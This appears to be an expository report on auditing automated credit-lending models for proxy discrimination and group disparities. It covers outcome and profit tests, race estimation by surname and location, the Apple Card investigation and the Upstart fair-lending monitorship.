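Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found a less predictable combination in a public dataset of German borrowers. The dataset contained no single women borrowing to buy a car, so a single applicant with a car loan had to be a man. They describe an applicant, Yahya, whom a model rated a good risk for reasons that included his marital status and the purpose of his loan. The explanation doesn't mention sex, but it could apply only to men. However, the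 rule comes from one dataset, and a larger sample might well include single women buying cars.

In the extreme case, every test described so far can miss a proxy that two signals form together. Suppose half of the protected group has both of two yes-or-no signals and half has neither, while everyone else has exactly one. Each signal is then present in 50% of both groups. Its correlation and mutual information with the group are zero, no value has an unusual group share, and adding group membership to a weighted sum doesn't change either signal's weight. Yet the two signals together identify the group perfectly, and a decision tree can combine them in two steps.

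One response is to train a second model to predict the protected characteristic from all the inputs together, as Navya and colleagues did for sex. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same type of model as the lender's, so that it can find the same kinds of combinations. This still measures only how well the inputs can predict the characteristic, not whether the lender's model uses them that way. Finding the particular combination responsible is harder, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and some will correlate with the protected characteristic by chance.

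Datta and colleagues instead search the finished model. For each part of a decision tree or regression, their program measures how strongly the part is associated with the protected group and how often the model's decision changes when the part's result is swapped for another person's. They tried it on a decision tree that predicted income from the census data, after removing sex from the inputs. The tree's first branch depended on relationship to the householder, which was strongly associated with sex and influential. The program then repaired the tree by replacing a later branch, based on education, with a constant. Relationship stayed in the model but changed far fewer decisions.

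The search requires full access to the model, and the number of parts to check can grow exponentially. It can also miss proxies that are each too weak to flag but together have a large effect, which is the most likely pattern in a model with hundreds of behavioural inputs. Datta and colleagues left neural networks to future work. Sharma, whose test has the same difficulty with combinations, recommends that lenders also compare the model's decisions across groups, which can reveal the harm even when nobody can find the proxy.

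## Testing a lender's results for bias

Auditors usually compare groups' approval rates, default rates, calibration or profit. Each measure can indicate bias where there is none or miss bias that exists.

### Approval rates, with and without controls

Suppose a lender judges every applicant's risk perfectly and approves anyone whose chance of default is 10% or less. It receives 100 applications from a protected group and 100 from a comparison group:

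| Chance of default | Protected group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 60 |
| 8% | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 |

The lender approves 60 people from the protected group and 80 from the comparison group, so its adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.75, even though it holds everyone to the same standard. A lender can also discriminate with an AIR of 1, as the bank did when it made offers at equal rates but chose keen applicants in white zip codes and lukewarm ones in Black zip codes.

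An auditor can use a regression to compare applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and so on. The result is unreliable if the lender knew something that the auditor doesn't. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data on American mortgage applications and found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving one or two percentage points unexplained. Data from automated underwriting systems, which don't receive the applicant's race, showed that risk factors missing from the regression explained at least part of the remaining gap.

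Controlling for too many variables is also a mistake. Suppose the lender in the earlier phone example refuses everyone who has the phone. It approves 100 of the 400 group members (25%) and 400 of the other 600 applicants (67%). If the auditor's regression includes the phone, the gap vanishes, because the lender treats everyone with the phone alike. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) call this included-variable bias in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. They propose estimating each person's risk, comparing decisions while controlling only for that estimate, and then checking how much unmeasured factors could change the result.

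When the lender is automated, a regression with controls has the same weakness as a coefficient-shift test on the lender's own decisions. Coots and colleagues point out that an auditor who controls for every input to a model that doesn't use race or sex will find that they have no further effect, even if the model badly misjudges one group's risk.

### Why default rates can differ under a single cutoff

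The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how loans turned out instead. He argued that if a lender accepts only exceptionally qualified minority applicants, those borrowers should repay more often than its others. This outcome test is popular partly because the auditor doesn't need to know what the lender knew about each applicant.

In the example above, the lender's 80 borrowers from the comparison group have 2.8 expected defaults, a rate of 3.5%. Its 60 borrowers from the protected group have 3.6 expected defaults, a rate of 6%. By Becker's test the lender was too lenient with the protected group, while the AIR suggested it was too strict, even though the lender applied the same cutoff to everyone.

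The test goes wrong because the cutoff determines only the risk of the last person accepted, while the default rate is an average over everyone accepted. More people in the comparison group have a risk far below the cutoff, which lowers that group's average. Economists call this problem inframarginality. The study of the British lender avoided it by comparing applicants near the cutoff, but that method relied on examiners who differed in leniency, and a fully automated lender has no examiners.

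Combining the two tests helps. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proved that, under one condition, a lender must be holding a group to a higher standard if that group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. In the example, the two tests give opposite results, so the combined test correctly finds too little evidence of discrimination. If the lender had accepted members of the protected group only when their risk was 2%, it would have approved 20% of them, and 2% of those would have defaulted. Both tests would then have correctly indicated bias against the group.

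The condition is that, as risk rises, the group's share of applicants at that level never switches between rising and falling. Roughly, the lender must find it about as hard to tell good risks from bad ones in each group. Suppose instead that all 100 applicants in one group have an 8% risk, while in another group 75 have a 2% risk and 25 have a 26% risk. Both groups average 8%. A lender with a 10% cutoff accepts everyone in the first group and 75% of the second, and the default rates are 8% and 2%. The combined test would wrongly indicate bias against the second group.

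Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately among applicants to an online lending platform, as well as in data on law schools, bail and policing. But they could observe repayment only for people who got loans. They also suggest that a large violation of the condition may itself be suspicious, because a lender can make members of one group look similarly risky by ignoring information about them.

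*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a more extreme example, about police searches. In two hypothetical situations, officers search 71% of one group of drivers and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. The officers need less suspicion to search the first group in one situation and the second group in the other. Both situations produce the same rates, so we can't tell from the rates which group faces discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues developed a way to estimate directly how much suspicion officers require for each group, but Gaebler and Goel object that its results depend on the exact form of the statistical model.

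### Comparing calibration and profit

An auditor who has the lender's risk scores can check calibration by comparing default rates between groups among people with the same score. This avoids the problem of inframarginality because the comparison doesn't depend on how many people in each group are far below the cutoff.

However, a lender can pass this test and still discriminate. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood have a 4% risk of default, the other half have a 20% risk, and income would distinguish the two groups. A lender that ignores income there can give everyone a score of 12%, which is perfectly calibrated, and refuse them all because its cutoff is 10%.

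An auditor without access to the scores can compare the lender's profits on different groups of borrowers. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 at 20% interest to one group, and 10 borrowers default without repaying anything. The other 90 repay $108,000, so the lender earns 8%. If 12 of 100 borrowers in another group default, the lender must charge that group about 22.7% to earn the same return. If it doesn't notice the group's higher risk and charges 20%, it earns only 5.6%.

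Default rates can therefore differ between groups that are equally profitable. A gap in profit suggests that the lender misjudged one group's risk, or charged another group more than its risk justified. Comparing profits works as a test only if the interest rate rises with risk. If everyone pays the same rate, safe borrowers are more profitable than risky ones, so each group's average profit again depends on its mix of safe and risky borrowers.

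### Returns on 79,251 personal loans

In the study now titled *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to a large American online lending platform. The platform's software approves or rejects applicants and sets interest rates without human involvement. The data covered 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019 and included each borrower's monthly repayments and all the risk variables the platform had used.

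The researchers combined the payments to and from each group and calculated the internal rate of return, which is the annual interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly as much as the money lent:

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
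| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

The lower returns suggest that Black borrowers and men got relatively favourable terms for their risk. Women paid almost the same rates as men although they defaulted less often. Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, but they also paid higher rates and earned the platform a similar return. Default rates alone can therefore mislead, since under Becker's test the higher default rate would suggest that the platform was lenient with Hispanic borrowers.

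Risk aversion does not explain the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so it would have accepted lower returns from these borrowers if they had been safer than average. But the researchers found that the platform lost a larger share of the money it lent to them. It had also set higher target returns for Black borrowers than for white ones, and for men than for women. Without some error in pricing, these loans should have been slightly more profitable than the others.

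Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers used a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 and estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The gaps remained, but this is weaker evidence than the actual returns because the estimates for people who turned down their offers came from a simple regression fitted to people who had accepted.

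### A blind model that misjudged risk

The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues could not compare them with actual defaults, which would have been the most direct way to look for a pricing error. They instead trained their own blind model on the same inputs. Its predictions were accurate for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. It noticeably underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women, which matches the gaps in returns.

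The platform's model might not have made the same errors, so the researchers also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. The rate should rise with the platform's estimate of risk, so these borrowers should have defaulted about equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. A regulator could repeat this check on other lenders without seeing their models.

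As in the phone example, people with the same inputs defaulted at different rates in different groups, but the reason is less clear here. Coots and colleagues suggest that some borrowers may have less access to friends or relatives who can help in a bad month. A lender could look for lawful inputs that capture such differences, but nobody knows which inputs would do so or how easy they would be to collect.

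The researchers also trained a version that received estimated race and sex. Its AUC was only slightly higher than the blind model's (66.7% compared with 66.5%), but its predictions matched actual default rates in every group. Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model misjudges a particular group.

If the platform used this version, the approval rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men. It would fall by three points for Black applicants and rise by about one point for other racial groups. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stay about the same for everyone else.

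American law forbids using race or sex in this way because it would be disparate treatment. The change would also lower the AIR for Black applicants. That gives anyone who mainly wants to narrow racial gaps in approval a reason to prefer the miscalibrated model, despite the objection that equally risky people should pay the same price. Pope and Sydnor's correction wouldn't resolve this disagreement, since it tends to worsen calibration.

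The profit test can't detect every kind of discrimination. If a lender rejected minority applicants at random but priced its remaining loans fairly, its returns would be equal across groups. The results also come from one platform, and borrowers were repaying these loans during the pandemic, when government payments may have helped some groups more than others. But other researchers have found similar errors in credit scores, so the pattern is less likely to be unique to this lender.

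### How errors in estimated race distort an audit

The platform could not ask borrowers their race, so it estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method American regulators also use. It estimated sex from first names.

BISG begins with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. For surname s and area g, the chance that someone belongs to racial group r is

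P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in that area, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The chance that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67%.

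The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group. This isn't quite true, since relatives often share a name and live near one another.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compares estimates from a version of BISG that also uses first names with the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters reported when they registered. Each voter was labelled with the most likely group. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black, but the method labelled only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

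These errors mix the groups together. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, for an AIR of 0.71. With North Carolina's error rates, and leaving out other groups, about 23% of the people labelled Black would be white, and 11% of those labelled white would be Black. If the errors were unrelated to approval, the auditor would see approval rates of 54.5% for people labelled Black and 67.8% for those labelled white. That gives an AIR of 0.80, which makes the lender look fairer than it is.

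However, the errors depend partly on where people live. Xin and colleagues matched voters in 100 zip codes to average car insurance prices for people of the same age and sex in the same zip code. By reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Errors that mixed the groups at random would have cut the gap to $1.71, but the gap by estimated race was $3.42. A white person who lives in a mostly Black area is more likely to be mislabelled as Black, and also faces that area's prices. Estimated race therefore partly measures neighbourhood and picks up price differences between neighbourhoods.

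This inflation is probably smaller in lending. The insurance prices were all for the same standard driver, so they varied only with location, age and sex, whereas a lender also uses each applicant's own credit record. Studies of mortgages and other loans have found errors in both directions, so an auditor can't correct the result by assuming that the true gap is always larger than the measured one.

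Coots and colleagues mostly weighted borrowers by their estimated probability of belonging to each racial group, so a borrower with a 67% chance of being Black counted as 67% of a Black borrower in their averages. Their results were similar when they gave everyone the most likely label instead. That is reassuring about the choice of method, but both methods used the same probabilities and could share the same errors. The researchers note that their results may understate the true gaps.

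### The Apple Card investigation

A dispute over the Apple Card shows how much an audit depends on access to the lender's data. In November 2019, about three months after the card launched, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher. Other customers made similar complaints. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it didn't consider sex when assessing applicants.

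RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) described Hansson's thread as an example of an algorithm audit. The thread prompted an investigation, but a collection of complaints is weak evidence of discrimination. People with unremarkable credit limits have little reason to post, and readers couldn't see the applicants' files.

Critics rightly said that Goldman's reply did not settle the question. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, warned that patterns of inequality could still influence decisions when applicants did not state their sex or race. MIT Technology Review's *There’s an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) argued that the algorithm had probably learned to repeat a history of giving women less credit. That was speculation, since nobody outside the bank knew how it had trained the model or what the model was meant to predict.

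New York's Department of Financial Services could demand evidence that the critics lacked. It reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed applicants and witnesses, and obtained underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, according to Banking Dive. *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* describes how the department examined the card's policies for signs that the bank had intentionally judged applicants by sex, and analysed the underwriting data for unequal outcomes.

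In March 2021 the department reported no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) lists the factors the bank used, including credit scores, income, debts and missed payments, and adds that they appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy.

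The department also suggested that couples might have been surprised because someone who uses a spouse's card as an authorised user may wrongly assume that they share the spouse's credit profile. It criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. By then, Goldman and Apple had changed a rule that made approved customers wait six months to appeal their credit terms.

These findings are much better evidence than the tweets about whether the bank treated similar applicants alike. But the department compared men and women with similar credit characteristics, and a model blind to sex will tend to pass that test if those characteristics are close to its own inputs. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied might have passed too, although it overcharged women relative to their risk. To detect that kind of error, the department would have needed to compare repayment as well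 as credit decisions, but the card was only three months old when the complaints began and had hardly any repayment record. The test also does not settle whether credit history is a fair input if women more often rely on a spouse's account.

Other lenders' data suggest that ignoring applicants' sex can hurt women. Sean Higgins, an economist at Northwestern University, and his collaborators studied 20,000 low-income people in the Dominican Republic, half of them women. In preliminary results that MIT Technology Review reported, 93% of the women qualified for more credit under a model trained only on women than under one trained on both sexes. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* describes simulations with a global fintech lender's data in which banning the use of applicants' sex substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit.

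Higgins favours letting lenders use such information. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, warned that changing the law could let lenders discriminate openly in ways regulators would struggle to police. A narrower reform would let lenders collect protected characteristics for testing but still bar their use in credit decisions. Auditors could then compare groups without guessing who belongs to each, though a lender that found a miscalibrated model would still need a lawful way to fix it.

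## The Upstart monitorship and the search for less discriminatory models

Few lenders let outsiders test their models and publish the results. Upstart, the American platform that uses education data to score applicants for partner banks, did so from 2020 to 2024. The tests covered proxies and unequal approval rates, and ended in a disagreement about how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow a racial gap.

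### The price of attending one college rather than another

Relman Colfax recounts in the first of its four reports that Upstart sorted colleges into groups by the average SAT or ACT scores of their incoming students and used the group, rather than the name of each applicant's college, as a variable in its model.

Officials had objected to similar variables before. In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, compared lenders' use of a college's average default rate to mortgage redlining. In 2014 a federal bank regulator barred Sallie Mae Bank from using that rate, after finding that this use violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Upstart had some protection from such action because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told it in a 2017 letter that the bureau had no present intention of bringing a fair lending case over the company's model.

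In 2020 an advocacy group tested the model from the outside. For the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020), researchers asked Upstart's website for quotes on a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt. The imaginary applicant was always a 24-year-old analyst in New York with a bachelor's degree, a $50,000 salary and $5,000 in savings. Only the college changed:

| College | Interest rate (APR) | Origination fee | Total cost over five years |
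|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State, a Hispanic-serving institution | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard, a historically Black university | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

Upstart replied that the centre had submitted 26 requests over two and a half months, all with the same person's credit report. Both the model and the credit report had changed during that time, and Upstart attributed about half of the price differences to these changes. It added that the Howard applicant had received a better rate than about half of the 26. The centre answered that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period it had used.

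Even by Upstart's account, those changes explained only about half of the gap, and the rest presumably came from the college. But the quotes are weak evidence of a pattern by race. The centre reported consistent findings across the colleges it tried but published results for only three, and imaginary applicants can't show how real Black and white applicants fare. The centre also fairly criticised the evidence on the other side, because the bureau's published figures compared Upstart's model with a more traditional one, which can't isolate the effect of education data on Upstart's own customers.

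### Three changes before the testing began

Upstart stopped grouping colleges by admission test scores before anyone tested its model. A review by Democratic senators, posted by Senator Warren's office, had warned that this grouping could discriminate because minority students are concentrated in colleges with lower average scores.

Second, it grouped colleges by how much their graduates earned. Earnings are more obviously related to repayment than test scores are, but they can also differ between colleges for reasons connected with race, such as employer discrimination.

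The third change dealt with part of that problem by comparing minority-serving institutions only with one another. Suppose their graduates earn $40,000 on average, and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. After this adjustment, which Upstart calls normalisation, the two groups of colleges are equal on average. The adjustment depends on the college's racial make-up, not the applicant's race, so a white graduate of Howard benefits as much as a Black one.

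The adjustment depends on which colleges count as minority-serving. Upstart included those where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group, and found more than 400. It rejected the federal definitions as too broad, because a college can qualify as Hispanic-serving with 25% Hispanic students, which would include many University of California campuses. But the 80% threshold excludes some colleges that prompted the dispute, such as New Mexico State, where no group made up more than 59% of students, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center. The adjustment also doesn't help a Black graduate of a mostly white college with low-earning graduates.

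Relman Colfax tested the model only after these changes and did not try to measure their effect, so its reports can't show whether the original grouping harmed minority borrowers, the question that started the dispute.

### What the parties agreed to

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) set out the terms agreed by the Fund, the Student Borrower Protection Center and Upstart. Upstart would pay for the monitor's work, up to $1.75 million, and the fee could not depend on the monitor's conclusions. Upstart would also give the monitor the data needed for the tests, but could withhold source code and other technical secrets that the tests did not require. The two groups promised that, while the agreement was in force, they would not sue over the platform's compliance with fair lending law.

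All three could comment on drafts, but the monitor had the final say on its recommendations. It could not publish Upstart's results on any specific test, so the public reports state that a ratio fell below a threshold without giving the ratio.

Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. If it refused, the groups could end the agreement and sue over the platform, but they could not ask a court to enforce the promise.

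### The search for close proxies

Relman Colfax hired Sentrana, a machine-learning firm, and the statistician Bernard Siskin to help with the tests. They first trained models to predict borrowers' race and national origin, sex and age from all of Upstart's inputs. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines two measures: the share of people placed in a group who belong there, and the share of the group's members whom the model finds. F1 runs from 0 to 1. These are the results from the second report, for race, and the third, for sex and age:

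| Characteristic | F1 from random guessing | Best F1 from Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

Relman Colfax considered the gains for race and sex too small to matter in practice. It then scored each variable separately and found none that passed its threshold for closer study as a proxy for race or sex, so it concluded that individual inputs were unlikely to be close proxies for either.

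That conclusion is reasonable for single variables, but combinations formed inside the model could still act as proxies. The firm advised Upstart to weigh that risk against the benefits of such a complex model. The firm also had only BISG estimates of race, whose errors can make race look harder to predict than it is. It didn't explain how large a gain would have counted as substantial, and as in the phone example, a variable's weight can be distorted even when the variable predicts group membership only modestly well.

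For age, some variables did pass the threshold, including the year of an applicant's most recent degree. The researchers then trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older ones, with and without these variables. Removing them made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one group, so the variables were useful for more than distinguishing older borrowers from younger ones.

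This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The usual standard for a close proxy is "solely or largely", and a small remaining effect rules out only "solely". The younger group also included people in their twenties and fifties, so graduation year could still have predicted default there by signalling age. That age range matters less in law, because the credit statute mainly protects older applicants and its regulation defines "elderly" as 62 or over.

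Upstart already capped the values of time-related variables so that they revealed less about applicants' age. A lender might record every account older than 120 months as 120 months old. After seeing the monitor's results, Upstart wrote this practice into a formal policy. Relman Colfax recommended lower caps for non-traditional variables such as graduation year, whose link to creditworthiness is less direct, and Upstart agreed.

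### From an approval gap to a search

Upstart's model predicts default and early repayment. Its software turns these predictions into an interest rate and rejects the applicant if the rate exceeds the maximum of every eligible partner bank. A group with higher predicted risk can therefore be refused more often at a bank with a low maximum rate, while at a bank with a high maximum, more of its members get loans but at higher interest rates.

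In data from early 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than white applicants and men. Only the adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants was below 0.90, the threshold below which the monitor would look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), and it was still below 0.90 a year later. Black, Hispanic and female applicants were also charged somewhat higher interest rates, but these gaps were below the monitor's threshold of 0.3 standard deviations.

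American employment regulators traditionally treat an AIR below 0.80 as a warning sign. Relman Colfax chose a stricter threshold of 0.90 because a lender can change an automated model and measure the effects fairly precisely, which is harder with a hiring process. An AIR below 0.90 did not mean Upstart had broken the law. Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

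The search for an alternative then went through these steps:

1. Choose a subset of the variables in Upstart's current model, which serves as the baseline.
2. Adjust the settings that govern training and train a new model on that subset. Changing only the settings, with every variable kept, can also produce a candidate.
3. Measure the new model's accuracy and its gaps between groups.
4. Use the results to choose the next subset, and repeat.
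5. Run the promising candidates through Upstart's pricing and approval software.

Even 50 variables have more than a quadrillion possible subsets, so the program can't try them all and concentrates on promising ones. It uses estimates of applicants' race to compare candidate models, but the finished model does not use race as an input.

A candidate also had to pass the usual checks on a new model and could not be meaningfully less accurate than the baseline. For any other group, it could not push the AIR below 0.90, lower an AIR that was already below that level, or make risk predictions meaningfully less accurate.

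The threshold of 0.90 makes these conditions easier to satisfy. In the monitor's example, an alternative model raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor's rule allows this change, which a rule against any worsening would block, because the AIR for women remains well above 0.90.

### Two candidates

Most candidates either lost too much accuracy or did not narrow the gap. Relman Colfax focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment. The score's formula is secret, and a higher score means lower accuracy.

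| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher, figure not published | At least 0.90 |
| Number of loans accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart would have earned more under either model because it collects a fee on each loan. Its partners, who bear the losses, would have earned less, and Upstart depends on their money.

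But the profit estimates are biased against the alternatives, because they treat the current model's predictions as correct and count any different prediction as an error. The researchers also found signs that the current model overpredicted default. As with any lender's data, nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

When the researchers looked only at default, Model 2 performed almost identically to the current model, with the same F1 score at every level of risk. Model 2 may therefore have lost accuracy mainly in predicting early repayment. But F1 depends only on whether each prediction falls on the right side of a cutoff, so there could also have been small errors in the default probabilities that didn't change the score. Model 4 did worse than Model 2 because it identified fewer of the borrowers who defaulted, although it was also less likely to label borrowers who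 didn't default as defaulters.

Relman Colfax concluded that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the method to future versions of its model instead of adopting Model 2. In its final report, Relman Colfax acknowledged that it had not checked whether Model 2 would predict risk less accurately for some groups.

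### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The recommendation depended on what "meaningfully less accurate" meant. Upstart tests a model by dividing its data into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the errors. The errors vary from part to part, so the average is uncertain. Relman Colfax estimated a standard error of 10 points, which means that if Upstart repeated the test on similar data, the average would fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax would accept an alternative whose average error was inside that range, as Model 2's was but Model 4's was not.

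Upstart instead measures the difference between two models directly, on the same parts of the data. Suppose the current model's errors on five parts are 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and an alternative's are 95, 105, 115, 125 and 135. The current model averages 110, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 115 falls inside the monitor's range. Yet the alternative is worse by five points on every part. The parts vary in difficulty, but they vary in the same way for both models, so this variation cancels out in the comparison. Huang and Hooker made a similar correction to the coefficient-shift test.

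Upstart has the better argument about how to detect a difference in accuracy, but Relman Colfax was asking whether the difference would matter to the business. It argued that a company that deploys a model knowing its error could be 10 points higher has implicitly accepted results in that range. It compared this to employers treating job applicants' test scores as equal when the scores are too close to be reliably different, which courts have allowed.

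However, the range is an awkward measure of what matters to a business because it narrows as the amount of test data grows. With 15 parts instead of five, Relman Colfax calculated a range of about 5 points, and Model 2 only just falls within it. More data could have excluded Model 2 even though the model would have cost investors the same amount.

Upstart's approach has the opposite weakness. Training makes the current model as accurate as possible on the chosen measure, so most fairer alternatives will score at least slightly worse, and with enough data even a trivial loss is statistically detectable. Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

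To see whether a small loss of accuracy would last, the researchers trained a simpler model and a less discriminatory version of it on loans made before December 2018. The fairer version's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, when it did better on two of five parts of the data. This supports the monitor's view only modestly, because the researchers had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so the 2019 loans were not entirely new to the fairer version.

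A fixed tolerance for lost accuracy would avoid the problems with both methods, and some banks already have one. For example, a bank that keeps using a model until its accuracy on newer data has fallen by more than 5% may also accept a fairer model that is up to 5% less accurate. Upstart argued that it could not adopt such a standard because its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. But it usually replaced a model only for a gain of at least one point, which makes it hard to argue that a loss of less than one point matters. This suggests a minimum tolerance of about one point, and Model 2 lost nearly five.

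The answer may also depend on which business needs the law recognises. If only creditworthiness counts, as in the cases Coots and colleagues reviewed, a court might give little weight to how accurately a model predicts early repayment, and Model 2 would look about as good as the current model. If investors' returns also count, Upstart's case is stronger. No court has settled this question, and the 2026 federal rule has made it less likely to come up outside home lending.

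### What Upstart changed

The parties never resolved the dispute, but Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every model update, searches for alternatives when an adverse impact ratio falls below 0.90, and applies the monitor's other conditions. It also adopted the proxy tests.

Upstart added a search method of its own, based on adversarial debiasing. In a common version, the lender trains two models together. One predicts default, and the other, called the adversary, tries to guess each borrower's group from the first model's predictions. The first model is trained to minimise

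prediction error − λ × (adversary's error).

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, training rewards the first model more for making the groups hard to tell apart, even if its predictions of default get worse. The lender can train versions with different values of λ and compare their accuracy and approval gaps. The lender needs group labels to train the model but not to score applicants. The method can encourage proxies, just as training a model to approve men and women at equal rates can.

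For approval gaps, Upstart planned to use this method only when an adverse impact ratio (AIR) fell below 0.80, citing its operating costs. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use a more traditional search. Relman Colfax recommended using the better method whenever the ratio was below 0.90, but did not check how well it worked.

Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, a type of lending that federal rules allowed for disadvantaged groups. The program would have offered lower rates based on the applicant's census tract, if partner banks agreed. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on or endorse it.

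In a joint press release with the two groups, Upstart (2024) welcomed the monitor's confirmation that its model "does not lead to pricing disparities" or include variables that implicate race, sex or age. This goes further than the findings, because the monitor found pricing gaps, though below its threshold, and some inputs that could predict age.

### How often fairer models exist

Alternatives like Model 2 are possible because equally accurate models can refuse different people. Suppose 200 Black and 800 white applicants seek loans, and two models disagree only on 100 borderline applicants, with each approving a different 50. The first approves 10 Black and 40 white borderline applicants, and the second approves the remaining 30 Black and 20 white ones. Six people in each group of 50 would default, so the models make the same number of mistakes, and a lender that looked only at accuracy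 would have no reason to prefer either. If both models also approve the same 110 Black and 590 white applicants from outside the borderline group, the AIR is 0.76 under the first model and 0.92 under the second.

A search that fails to find a less discriminatory model doesn't prove that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can sometimes determine whether one does. It looks for the weighted-sum model with the smallest gap that still meets set limits on errors, and either produces an alternative or certifies that no model of that type qualifies. On consumer finance data, they found that ordinary models can discriminate unnecessarily. But a certificate for weighted-sum models doesn't rule out an alternative among more flexible models like Upstart's.

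The research organisation FinRegLab reported in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) that automated search methods such as adversarial debiasing generally offered better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than dropping variables.

It is harder to know whether an alternative model will stay fairer with new applicants. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that someone who already knows who in a fixed group repaid can almost always find a fairer model for that group. But that model may only fit the group's quirks. Suppose a lender tries 100 models that all have a true AIR of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.02. The best of them will appear to have an AIR of about 0.85, and will probably fall back to 0.80 with new applicants. A lender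 can guard against this by choosing a model on one set of data and measuring its AIR on another.

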